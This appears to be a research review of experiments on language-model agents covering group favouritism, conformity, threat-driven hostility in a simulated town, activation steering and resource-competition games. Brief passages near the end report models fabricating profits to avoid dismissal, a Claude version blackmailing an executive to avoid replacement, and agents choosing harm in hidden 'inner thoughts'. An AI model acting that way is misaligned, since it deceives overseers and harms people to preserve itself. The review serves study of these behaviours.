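An agent might be repaying those who treated it well rather than conforming to its group. Its log contains only allocations in which it gave or received points, so an agent that has seen its group favour its own members has also received more from that group than from the other. An agent whose group favours outsiders gets fewer points as a result. Conformity and repayment predict the same choices in the first three histories. They predict different choices in the fourth, where the stronger models' choices fit repayment better.

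The favouritism may also come from habit. Agents that saw only their own past allocations could not have been reciprocating or copying other members, yet most models showed nearly as much favouritism as with the full history. For gpt-4.1-mini, it was 5.07 points, compared with 5.97 with the full history. These agents may be inferring the group's norm from their own behaviour, as Chen suggests, or they may just be repeating what they did before.

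Expectations may also matter in people. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) found that among 287 people in minimal groups, those who cooperated more with their own group were mostly those who expected more cooperation from it. An agent whose group has been generous has reason to expect more generosity, though in Chen's single decisions the recipients have no chance to return the favour.

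On every account, the favouritism comes from the content of the record and can be reversed by changing it. But which account is right matters for predicting what an agent does when the group treats that agent differently from others.

### Models that start out fair

Group influence does affect gpt-6-astra, although live play did not show it. Under the scripted history in which each group favours itself, the model's favouritism rose to 5.61. In live play it split the points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies, whether or not it had a history. All eight agents there were copies of the same model and opened with an even split, so the history they observed was also even, and they conformed to it.

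The model conforms mostly to others, whose favouritism moved it by 4.96 points, compared with only 0.23 for its own past favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaves similarly. A developer who tested a group made up only of one of these models would find no bias, but would not learn how the model behaves when it joins a group that already shows favouritism.

Claude Opus 5.5 also starts out fair, but it copies its group's generosity towards outsiders and mostly doesn't copy favouritism towards its own side. It gave the other side 3.23 points more when its group favoured the other side, but hardly followed when its group favoured itself (0.83 points). It also repaid the generous outsider. Chen doesn't establish why the model responds this way. Training that discourages unfair treatment could produce this asymmetry, but that is a guess, and the evidence is eight runs per condition with one model.

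A similar combination of conformity and built-in preference appears in experiments on opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extend the majority-following formula from their earlier work with a term *h* for the model's own bias:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

As before, *m* is the lead of the first opinion and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If β is large and *h* is small, a population can stay with whichever opinion it starts from, even if its members would choose the other from an even start. If *h* is large enough, the population reaches its preferred opinion from any start. The threshold for *h* depends on β, and the formula gives about 0.27 for β = 2.

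They tested this with nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions. For example, when fifty agents running Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, they always came to support self-identification. When 90% of them started out supporting classification by biological sex, nearly every run ended with the group supporting it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents ended up supporting renewable energy regardless of the starting split.

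In these terms, gpt-6-astra resembles a model with strong conformity and almost no bias, and Opus 5.5 resembles one with a bias against favouring its own side. The comparison is loose, because dividing points is not the same as stating an opinion. Chen's scripted tests also end in single decisions, so nobody has shown that a population of gpt-6-astra agents would maintain a one-sided norm if they were free to keep playing.

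### Conformity in other experiments

Research without groups or points supports the idea that language models copy others. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) gave twelve open models simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two squares matched the colour of a third. They used only images that the model always judged correctly on its own, then told it that other participants had given the wrong answer. As the number of participants giving the wrong answer grew, some models came close to giving it every time.

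Models conformed more on harder images, as one would expect if they treat other answers as information. But most models also conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer, which adds no information about the colours. Models also followed participants from their own arbitrary group, "Group X", more than unlabelled participants, and followed those from another group less.

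*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested conformity on a question with no right answer. Each of six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that several colleagues preferred the other. Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret, and five switched more often when the vote would count in a performance review. Most of the models therefore respond to cues of social approval even when they have nothing to learn from the others, although they may just be writing what a person in a meeting would do.

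One of their tests resembles Chen's test with newcomers. Each model read about past meetings in which a large majority had followed a colleague in a green shirt, then heard from a stranger in either a green shirt or a yellow one. Three of the six models followed the stranger more often when the shirt was green, one did so more often when it was yellow, and two never followed the stranger. One agent's influence can therefore transfer to another that shares an irrelevant feature, but the result is much less consistent than Chen's.

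Agents can conform without being told to fit in. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) removed two parts of the prompt given to eight models: a statement that others seemed to support an opinion, and the goal of fitting in. Removing the statement lowered conformity by 3 percentage points on average, and removing the goal lowered it by 14. Agents that only watched the group's conversation still conformed.

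The newest models also conform to some extent. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked each of six models to fill a gap in a sentence a hundred times, to measure how often it chose each word. The model then had to choose between the word it had chosen most often and another that ten participants had supposedly picked. When the participants' word was one the model sometimes used itself, that word's share of the model's choices rose by between 33 percentage points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 73 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). When the word had a very different meaning, the increase was about zero. A group therefore seems to move models mainly between answers they already find plausible. If the same is true of dividing points, an agent would copy a lopsided split only if it already found such a split acceptable.

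These experiments also complicate Chen's picture of individuals overriding the group. In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, conformity dropped sharply when a fifth of the participants gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues added one correct peer to a wrong majority from the model's own group. The models adopted the wrong answer about as often as before when that peer belonged to the same group, but more often when it belonged to the other group, 21.4% of the time instead of 16.7%. Labelling a dissenter as a member of the other group can therefore strengthen the majority's influence, though this increase disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

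None of these studies tested how agents divide something after being given a shared history. They make conformity a likely explanation for Chen's results, but they don't replicate those results.

### Mistreatment by one's own group

If agents favour a group because of how it behaves, they should stop favouring it when it behaves badly. To test this, Chen added five scripted rounds to the real ten-round histories. In these rounds, two named members of each agent's own group targeted that agent while the other members went along. The agents then divided points and rated how strongly they identified with each group.

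On all fifteen OpenAI models, the agents' stated identification with their own group turned negative. On twelve of them, the agents also stopped giving to members of their group who had not taken part in the offence. They kept 8 or 9 of the 10 points for themselves rather than favouring the other group. When they had to deal directly with one of the two offenders, they gave that agent almost nothing.

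This is withdrawal rather than retaliation. Agents could refuse to give points but couldn't take any away, so the experiment can't show whether they would have hurt the offenders if they had been able to.

Agents withdrew more when they were offered a way out. In runs with three groups, agents could spend 3 of their 10 points to leave. On 13 models, no agent that had been treated normally did so. On 14 of the 15 models, 92% to 100% of agents left after their own group mistreated them. When the other group was the aggressor, most agents that left went to the neutral third group. Every gpt-4.1 agent left in this case, although none had said it would, so what agents say about their loyalty does not reliably predict what they do.

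### Attack by the other group

In another set of runs, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent for five rounds. This did not consistently increase the agent's favouritism towards its own group, which rose by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 points on gpt-5.1.

This result is weaker because several of the stronger models already gave their own group every point they awarded, so an attack could not have raised that share. The result for gpt-6-astra is more informative because that model started from an even split. After the attack, it rated its identification with its own group 4.5 points higher on a scale from −6 to 6 and treated the agents it knew differently, but it still divided points evenly between strangers from the two groups. It seems to have reacted to particular attackers without turning against everyone in their group.

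### What repairs the damage

Without any remedy, the agents' attachment to their group did not recover within fifteen neutral rounds on most of the models for which Chen reports the full course. Chen tried three remedies after the mistreatment: the offenders apologised, the offenders gave the points back, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The results below are for gpt-5.6-terra, fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended.

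| Remedy | Stated identification (−6 to 6) | Favouritism towards own group |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Apology | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| Points returned | 0.3 | 6.9 |
| Public reprimand | 1.6 | 9.3 |

The reprimand was the most effective remedy for 14 of the 15 models, which is some of the better evidence that agents were conforming to the group rather than repaying the treatment they received. An agent that only repaid its treatment should respond most to getting its points back, but the reprimand returned no points and stated what the group approves of. It also included a statement that the other members were now on the agent's side, so hope of better treatment could explain part of the recovery. Chen ran the remedies in separate batches of six runs each, so small differences between them mean little.

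No remedy restored the offenders' standing with their victim. With the stronger models, the victim still gave them almost nothing at the end, even though it was favouring the rest of the group again.

Agents also treated the member and the group separately when an uninvolved member cheated in a tournament. The cheater's share fell to zero on 14 of the 15 models, but favouritism towards other members changed by less than 1 point on 14 of the 15. Chen had predicted that a winner who shared the prize would, by contrast, make agents more generous to the whole group. This didn't happen, except perhaps on the two smallest models. Chen explains that one act changes a member's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after the prediction had failed. Testing it would require a history in which several members share their winnings over several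 rounds.

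## Perceived threat as a cause of hostile action

The agents in Chen's experiments could refuse to give points, but they had no way to hurt anyone. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) put agents in a simulated town where they could insult, threaten or attack each other. The researchers varied whether the agents read that they felt threatened by another group. Reading this is different from feeling threatened, and what the results show depends heavily on that difference.

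The experiment draws on integrated threat theory, which distinguishes material threats (to a group's safety or resources) from symbolic threats (to its values or traditions). Unlike realistic conflict theory, the theory concerns what people believe about the other group, so a perceived threat can matter even when nothing is scarce. Researchers disagree about which kind of threat matters more, partly because the two usually occur together in real conflicts, but an experimenter can separate them in a simulation.

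### The town and the threat statements

The town has 25 agents, each with its own age, personality and job, such as owning a café or running a pharmacy. They plan their days, walk around, talk to whoever they meet and remember what happened. All use Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, and each run lasts three simulated days.

The software randomly put 12 agents in one group and 13 in the other. It told each agent only which group it belonged to and that another group existed. It also gave each agent four private statements about how it felt, two on material threat and two on symbolic threat. In a run with material threat alone, a member of Group A would read that she "strongly feels physically threatened by Group B" and strongly feels economically threatened, but does not feel that her values or traditions are threatened. Members of Group B read the same about Group A.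 The software kept adding the statements to the agents' perceptions and memories, so they were present whenever an agent planned, acted or spoke.

Abdurahman and colleagues ran each of the four conditions (no threat, material threat, symbolic threat, and both threats) ten times. The statements had no basis in the town. When a run began, neither group had attacked the other or taken anything from it.

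To count hostile acts, the study used a larger Mistral model to classify each action between members of different groups as hostile or not, based on a description of the action. The model's instructions listed physical and verbal attacks, threats, harassment, trolling and discrimination as hostile. This definition is broad enough that discrimination can include mere favouritism, and an angry speech counts as much as an assault. In one act that counted, an agent arrived late to a discussion, interrupted it to attack Group B's motives and shouted his closing remarks. Abdurahman and colleagues report accuracy scores for the programs that classified the agents' language, but not for the model that classified hostile acts.

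### How much the statements raised hostility

The main statistical model predicts the share of an agent's actions in each hour that are hostile:

log(hostile share) = constant + 0.33*M* + 0.16*S* − 0.15*MS* − 0.46*C* + other terms

*M* is material threat, *S* is symbolic threat, and *C* is the agent's rate of non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour. The other terms are time and the agent's hostility in the previous hour.

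The paper doesn't include the numbers used to code "threat" and "no threat", which are needed to convert these coefficients into rates. If they are 1 and 0, material threat alone multiplies the hostile share by e^0.33, or 1.39. If they are 1 and −1, the two conditions are two units apart and the interaction term also changes, so the effect is much larger. The table gives the hostile share under each coding, relative to runs whose statements denied both threats.

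| Threat in the statements | Coded 0 and 1 | Coded −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic only | 1.17 | 1.86 |
| Material only | 1.39 | 2.61 |
| Both | 1.40 | 2.66 |

The standard errors suggest that the second coding, −1 and 1, was used. They are 0.06 for all three threat coefficients, as expected with that coding in a balanced design. With 0 and 1, the standard error of the interaction would be about 1.4 times the other two. So material threat probably raised hostility by a factor of about 2.6. Under either coding, symbolic threat raised hostility when it was the only threat but had almost no additional effect when material threat was also present.

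Hostile acts remained rare. The constant in a town-level version of the model implies that about one action in a thousand was hostile. For a typical agent, the rate was only about one in 20,000, so a few agents must have committed most of the hostile acts. Across agents, the correlation between being in a material-threat run and the rate of hostile acts was just 0.05. Which agents were hostile therefore depended far more on personality or chance events within a run than on the threat statements.

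The conflict was only weakly self-reinforcing. Hostility peaked early and then tended to fall, although the statements stayed the same, and a hostile hour made the next hour only slightly more hostile.

The 37,105 hourly records behind these estimates come from only 40 runs. Abdurahman and colleagues found the same pattern in two further batches, one of which had 160 runs and also varied where the groups lived and how large they were. In both further batches, material threat alone roughly doubled hostility under the −1 and 1 coding. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but these batches used the same model, town and kind of statements, so they can't show whether the effect would appear elsewhere.

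In an earlier pilot, the prompts also stressed how important the groups were and what values their members shared. There, material threat alone raised hostility by a factor of only about 1.6. The typical agent was more hostile across the pilot as a whole, perhaps because the emphasis on group identity raised hostility even without a threat. But the pilot was a separate batch, so other differences could be responsible.

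### Favouritism as a step towards hostility

A mediation analysis tests whether a cause works through an intermediate step. Here the proposed step is ingroup bias. To measure it, the software copied an agent's current state and asked the copy to rate whether its own group was more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than the other. These ratings are stated opinions, so they measure favouritism less directly than agents' treatment of each other does.

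The indirect effect of threat on hostility is the effect of threat on bias multiplied by the effect of bias on hostility an hour later. The direct effect is the rest of threat's effect on hostility.

| Threat | Effect on bias | Effect of bias on hostility | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Symbolic | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

On this account, symbolic threat makes agents more hostile by improving their view of their own group relative to the other, while material threat also leads to hostility directly. According to *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (2025), earlier studies similarly linked perceived threat in people to bias between groups, usually through a more positive view of one's own group.

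However, the difference between the two direct effects is uncertain, because their 95% intervals overlap widely (0.02 to 0.37 for material threat and −0.21 to 0.21 for symbolic threat). The link between bias and hostility is also only a correlation, because the experimenters varied the threat but not the bias. Remembering a quarrel might make an agent both rate the other group lower and be more likely to attack it, even if the rating itself has no effect. Experimenters could test this better by telling some agents that their group is more moral, without mentioning a threat, and measuring whether they become more hostile.

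A separate hiring test in the same town measured favouritism in behaviour. Six agents with businesses or similar roles looked for staff and were less likely to decide in favour of a candidate from the other group. Both kinds of threat increased this bias.

### Hateful language

The statements affected what agents said much more than what they did. With the −1 and 1 coding, material threat alone raised the rate of hateful language about twelvefold. An hour with more hateful language was not followed by more hostile acts (estimated effect −0.05, interval −0.11 to 0.00).

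Still, the agents that used hateful language were largely the same ones that acted with hostility, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two rates across agents. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that hateful language expresses the threat rather than spreading the conflict. That may be right, but the program that detected hateful language was fairly inaccurate, which makes a real effect harder to find. The analysis would also miss any effect that ended within the hour or reached a third agent through gossip.

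### Contact, segregation and group size

If the contact rate is in standard deviations, as is usual in such models, the coefficient of −0.46 means that an agent with one standard deviation more friendly contact had a 37% lower rate of hostile acts in the next hour. Abdurahman and colleagues describe contact as a buffer against escalation. But the study did not assign how much friendly contact each agent had, so the lower rate may only reflect peaceful periods that would have continued anyway.

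The measure also counts only non-hostile contact, so it leaves out meetings that went badly. Much of what happened at the shared meals at Robbers Cave, for example, would not have counted. The result is therefore poor evidence that bringing hostile groups together would calm them.

Segregation is a better test because the experimenters controlled it. In half of the 160 additional runs, they housed each group in its own part of town, which reduced friendly contact between groups. If such contact were the main influence on hostility, hostility should have risen. Instead, it fell in the town as a whole, probably because the agents had fewer chances to attack each other.

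Some runs had a majority of 20 agents and a minority of 5. In these runs, hostility was concentrated in the majority, especially in segregated towns. The town-level coefficients are −0.95 for segregation, 0.51 for belonging to the majority and 1.03 for the interaction between them. The paper again doesn't give the coding, but under either of the two codings above, segregation raised the majority's hostility by less than a fifth and cut the minority's by at least 60%. The concentration therefore came mostly from the minority being less hostile. Nobody told the agents how large the groups were or that they lived apart, so any effect must have come through whom they met. In the model for individual agents, none of these three effects was statistically significant.

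### Steering the model from inside

Abdurahman and colleagues also looked inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. To find a pattern for material threat, they gave the model 120 short scenes in which another group was threatening, such as people surrounding a bus and forcing passengers off. They gave it another 120 in which the group was helpful, such as a neighbouring district putting on extra buses. The difference between the average activations is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations:

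*v* = mean activation for threatening scenes − mean activation for harmless scenes

They did the same for symbolic threat. On 300 new scenes of each type, the vectors separated threatening scenes from harmless ones, and another vector separated the two kinds of threat. The statements used in the town also activated the intended patterns.

Steering tests whether such a pattern affects behaviour. While the model writes, the software adds the vector, scaled to a standard length, to its activations:

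*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength. For this test, Abdurahman and colleagues made threat vectors from the town's own statements, and a hostility vector from hostile and calm replies they had told the model to write. They then steered the model as it responded to everyday encounters, such as a member of Group B bumping into its shoulder and apologising. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 (friendly) to 5 (threats or violence), with 2 as neutral.

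| Vector added | Rating without steering | Rating with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Material threat | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.33 | 1.70 |

The hostility vector had a very large effect, but it was derived from hostile replies, so the result shows that steering works on this model and is not evidence about threat. The threat vectors made the replies less friendly even though no threat appeared in the prompt, which is some evidence that the model's internal response to threat influences its behavior. However, the effect was small, and the average reply was still on the friendly side of neutral.

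The results also don't explain why material threat mattered more in the town. Steering towards symbolic threat had a slightly larger effect than steering towards material threat, and the symbolic statements activated the hostility pattern more strongly than the material ones.

It is also hard to use these vectors to show that agents respond to a threat rather than to a sentence about one. The vectors come from the model's response to the statements, so adding them may be much like putting the statements back into the prompt. Abdurahman and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors can carry over context from the original text. When the vectors were added at high strength, the replies broke down into repeated fragments about survival.

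In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then changed only a number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user had taken. The "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, although the prompt never mentioned fear. A similar test for threat could vary how many members of Group B were approaching, without describing anyone's feelings.

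### Feeling threatened or reading about it

A language model that continues a text about a frightened person will tend to write what frightened people do. The agents in the town may therefore have been following a cue in the prompt rather than judging that they were in danger. When asked to rate how threatened they felt from 1 to 7, they answered close to 7 if the statements they were given asserted the threat and close to 1 if the statements denied it. Abdurahman and colleagues take these ratings as confirmation that the manipulation worked, but an agent could give the same ratings by repeating what it had just read.

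The comparison may also exaggerate the effect. In the runs without a threat, agents repeatedly read that they did not feel threatened. This could have made them calmer than agents given no such statements, but no runs left the statements out for comparison.

Material and symbolic threat had different effects, which rules out the explanation that any strong negative feeling about Group B has the same effect. But one would expect the same difference from a writer, since characters in fiction are more likely to fight over their safety than over their traditions. The experiment had no statements about strong feelings unrelated to threat, such as envy of Group B, or about a threat from something else, such as a storm. Abdurahman and colleagues also kept the wording fixed to avoid changing its meaning. In Chen's experiments, rewording the prompt removed the history effect in some models, so the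 threat effect may also depend on wording.

An agent that acts on claims about threats in prompts or other agents' messages may do harm even if it has not judged the danger for itself. People are susceptible to this too. In *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* (2025), leaders often invoked self-defence against groups that posed no threat, and their followers then spent more on fighting those groups. The town experiment is reasonable evidence of what Mistral agents do after reading that they feel threatened, but much weaker evidence that another group's actions would make agents feel threatened.

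Chen's runs in which the other group attacked an agent come closer to testing this, but the agents could not strike back. In other studies, the threat comes from the situation, but there are no groups. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had four models from 2025 manage a company's accounts and told them in the prompt that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported the results correctly for two profitable years. In the third year of losses, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 invented a profit in four of five trials, and Qwen3 did so in two of five. The models had to infer the danger from the accounts, so they weren't simply acting out a feeling that the prompt had given them. But wanting to hide poor results could have been a motive in itself.

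Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which summarizes work by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from company emails that another AI system was about to replace it. Across a set of similar scenarios, the model blackmailed the executive responsible for the replacement in 22% of trials. Steering it with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering it with the "calm" vector lowered it. This is stronger evidence than the town provides that an internal response to a threat can lead to a harmful act. However, the released version rarely blackmails anyone, and the victim was an individual rather than a member of a rival group.

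### Would other models turn hostile?

Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral because agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 showed no hostility in preliminary tests or refused to produce it. This was a sensible choice, since studying what changes the level of hostility requires agents that are sometimes hostile. However, the factor of 2.6 therefore applies to a model selected because its agents would act with hostility.

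Other models don't always suppress hostility. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found that GPT-4o agents running out of energy attacked another agent in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude agents never attacked. In the simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), populations running Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash became extremely violent. That study did not vary perceived threat, so it shows that these models can become violent but not that a threat caused the violence.

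How often models choose harm can vary greatly between models and between prompts. Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models a thousand scenarios in which the model could save itself by harming others. They asked for a "superficial thought" to show the user and an "inner thought" to keep hidden, each with its own choice. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%. Asking for a secret thought may prompt a model to write as a villainous character, so GPT-5-Chat's 92.7% is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

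No published study appears to have repeated the town experiment with models released in 2026. Such a study would need to let agents discover a threat through events and include some runs with no description of the agents' feelings in the prompt.

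## Scarce resources and individual payoffs

In the simulated town, agents read that another group threatened them, although neither group had taken anything from the other. Experiments on scarcity instead give agents something to compete for, such as a limited number of places, and usually don't mention groups or feelings. If the agents still work against each other, the payoffs alone may explain why.

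Suppose four delivery robots share two charging points. If all four conclude from yesterday's empty chargers that now is a good time to charge, they will arrive together and block each other. Each robot does best by doing the opposite of what most of the others do, so no fixed rule works if all of them follow it. Over time, some robots may get into the habit of charging at that time and others into the habit of staying away, even though the robots are identical and no label sorts them into groups.

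The economist Brian Arthur described this situation in 1994 as the El Farol Bar problem, after a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Whitehead showed in 2008 that simple learning agents split into those that keep going to the bar and those that keep staying away. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 language-model agents that could talk to each other formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

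### The capacity game

In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three or four agents that do not talk to each other share a resource with room for one or two of them. In each round, every agent either requests a unit or stays out, without seeing the others' choices. If the requests fit within the capacity, each agent that made one gains a point and each that stayed out loses one. If the requests exceed the capacity, the resource is overloaded and the payoffs are reversed. The agents know the capacity, the number of players, and the total demand in the last five to ten rounds. They are prompted to win as many points as they can.

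The study used 154 agents in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When four agents shared a resource with two places, large models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and small models in 53.8%. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable models can coordinate worse, but they acknowledge that the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the software added randomness.

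The comparison with coin flips depends on how the coin is weighted. Mori and Johnson choose a coin that makes average demand equal to capacity. With three agents and one place, it comes up "ask" a third of the time and overloads the resource in 25.9% of rounds. But the agents' goal was to win points, and by the paper's own calculation, a fair coin wins the most points in that game, though it overloads the resource in 50% of rounds. Frequent overload therefore doesn't always mean that the agents played badly, even though it is a problem for whoever runs the system.

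### Three types of agent, or three tribes?

Mori and Johnson then used a standard algorithm to sort the 154 agents into three clusters by how they had behaved.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked | Requests that succeeded | Longest wait, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 13.1% | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 62.4% | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 10.1% | 73.5 |

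Despite their names, Opportunistic agents ask for the resource more often than Aggressive ones, and they lose a point nearly every time. Conservative agents hardly ever get the resource, but they gain a point whenever they sit out an overloaded round.

Each of these clusters is a set of agents with similar strategies. The paper calls them tribes and compares them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but members of a tribe treat each other differently from outsiders, and these agents had no way to do that. They couldn't communicate, didn't know which agents had made requests, and had no action aimed at a particular agent. The algorithm also pooled all 43 runs, so most agents in a cluster never interacted.

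Even the strategies came partly from the prompts, which gave most agents a personality. Of the agents told they were cautious and preferred to stay home when in doubt, 58% were Conservative, while 73% of those told they were optimists were Opportunistic. When three agents with the same personality shared one place, they overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds if they were cautious and 89% if they were optimists. Personality prompts don't fully explain the strategies, since agents without a personality also ended up in different clusters.

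In the runs with a single personality, overload happened mostly because the agents asked too often. Mori and Johnson suggest that it happens because the models reason alike and so ask at the same time, but the agents' choices in these runs were almost uncorrelated. Independent requests are enough to explain the result, since three agents that each ask 80% of the time will overload a single place in 90% of rounds.

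Some of the paper's figures also appear inconsistent. It reports that 19 of the 20 agents in its large-model runs with four players were Aggressive, and that Aggressive agents took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. With two places, an overload takes at least three requests. If these are the runs that overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, their agents took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. The Aggressive cluster has only 42 members, so these 19 would have raised its average above 21% even if the other 23 had never taken part in one. Either the figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong, which is another reason not to rely on the comparison of model sizes.

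### Tribes written into the software

A follow-up by Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, does include tribes, but the software creates them. Seven agents run very small language models, such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. A model reads a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns probabilities to the next number. The software adds up the probabilities of all numbers that fit within the capacity, which gives the model's forecast *f* that there will be room. It then calculates the probability that the agent asks:

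P(ask) = *d* *f* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

Here *d* is the agent's disposition. An agent with *d* = 1 follows the forecast, and an agent with *d* = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent was an independent weighted coin, and the others added learning, different models, or both. In the fifth, the software also put agents into tribes, tracked their loyalty and moved disloyal agents to the tribe with the most similar disposition. This usually produced two tribes of three and one agent on its own, and occasionally one tribe of three and one of four.

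When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simple coins caused the least overload. With more room, the populations with different models and learning did better. Among 15 agents, tribes lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 6 and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 10.

These results show how such tribes affect a shared resource, but they can't show that scarcity creates tribes. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form similar groups without the added software. "Intelligence" in the title mostly means the features Johnson built around the models, since the models themselves didn't improve.

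The paper also reports that some individuals do well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet tribe members who followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Nearly all their wins came from correctly staying away, since an agent could win by using the resource in only 8.5% of rounds.

### Seven agents and four places

How agents group together affects how often they overload a shared resource. Suppose that seven agents share a resource with four places and each asks for one half the time, so average demand is 3.5. If each agent decides independently by tossing a fair coin, there are 128 equally likely outcomes. Five agents ask in 21 of them, six in 7, and all seven in 1, so the resource is overloaded with probability 29/128, or 22.7%.

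| How the seven agents decide | Overload with four places | Overload with three places |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses its own coin | 22.7% | 50% |
| One coin decides for all seven | 50% | 50% |
| Blocs of three and four, one coin per bloc | 25% | 50% |
| Blocs of three and four take turns | 0% | 50% |

If all seven agents follow one coin, demand is either zero or seven. If a bloc of three and a bloc of four take turns, demand alternates between three and four and never exceeds the capacity of four. This benefit depends on taking turns. If each bloc tosses its own coin instead, both ask at once a quarter of the time, so demand exceeds capacity slightly more often than with seven separate coins. With a capacity of only three, the bloc of four exceeds it on every one of its turns, and taking turns is no better than seven separate coins.

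A formula in Mori and Johnson's appendix describes the same effect. If *N* agents each ask with probability *p*, and the average correlation between two agents' choices is ρ, then

variance of demand = *N* *p*(1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

If each of the seven agents flips its own coin, ρ is 0 and the variance is 1.75. If they all share one coin, ρ is 1 and the variance is 12.25. When the blocs take turns, agents in the same bloc always match and agents in different blocs never do, so ρ is −1/7 and the variance falls to 0.25.

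The agents act as two camps that make room for each other, and every agent gets the resource half the time. An observer who recorded which agents acted together would see two perfectly separate camps doing the opposite of each other in every round, but this pattern is not evidence that the camps are opposed to each other, let alone hostile.

The arrangement is fragile, though, because an agent could harm the other bloc without losing any more points than it would by waiting. When the bloc of four is using the resource, an agent from the other bloc could also request it and cause an overload. Under the game's payoffs, that agent would lose one point, the same as if it had waited, while each of the four would lose a point instead of gaining one.

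Johnson mentions alternating blocs to explain why, when there are four places, agents that follow their forecasts win about as often as agents that oppose them. In the paper's own baseline, each agent asks for a place at random with probability 4/7, so average demand equals capacity. By the same calculation, these random agents overload the resource 35.9% of the time.

### When many agents use the best model

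*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tests more cleanly whether copies of a strong model interfere with each other. Eleven agents each choose side A or side B. Those on the less popular side gain a point, and the rest lose one. Some agents run Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others run the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All of them read the same neutral prompt, which includes the last three winning sides, and none is assigned a personality.

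A single Pro agent did slightly better than the Flash-Lite agents, by 0.11 points per round. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the others by 0.33 points. Pro agents tended to choose the same side as each other, with a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, whereas the choices of Flash-Lite agents were almost unrelated. When all six Pro agents choose the same side, they are a majority of the eleven agents and lose, so they lose more often when their choices are more strongly correlated.

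Chong and colleagues derive the share of strong agents at which the advantage should vanish:

*f** = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Here ε is how far the weaker agents predictably lean towards one side, and *q* is how reliably a strong agent picks the other side. The estimates ε = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737 give a predicted share of 0.14, or between one and two agents out of eleven. This agrees with the measured result, although the plausible range for the prediction runs from 0.07 to 0.25.

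All-Pro populations lost 0.40 points per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for all-Flash-Lite populations. Eleven agents choosing by fair coin flip would lose about 0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance and the stronger one did worse. Each mixture had only one to three runs. Personalities can't explain this result. The Pro agents made similar choices because they were copies of one model reading nearly the same text, and they lowered each other's scores without any sign of conflict.

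### Learning to shoot over apples

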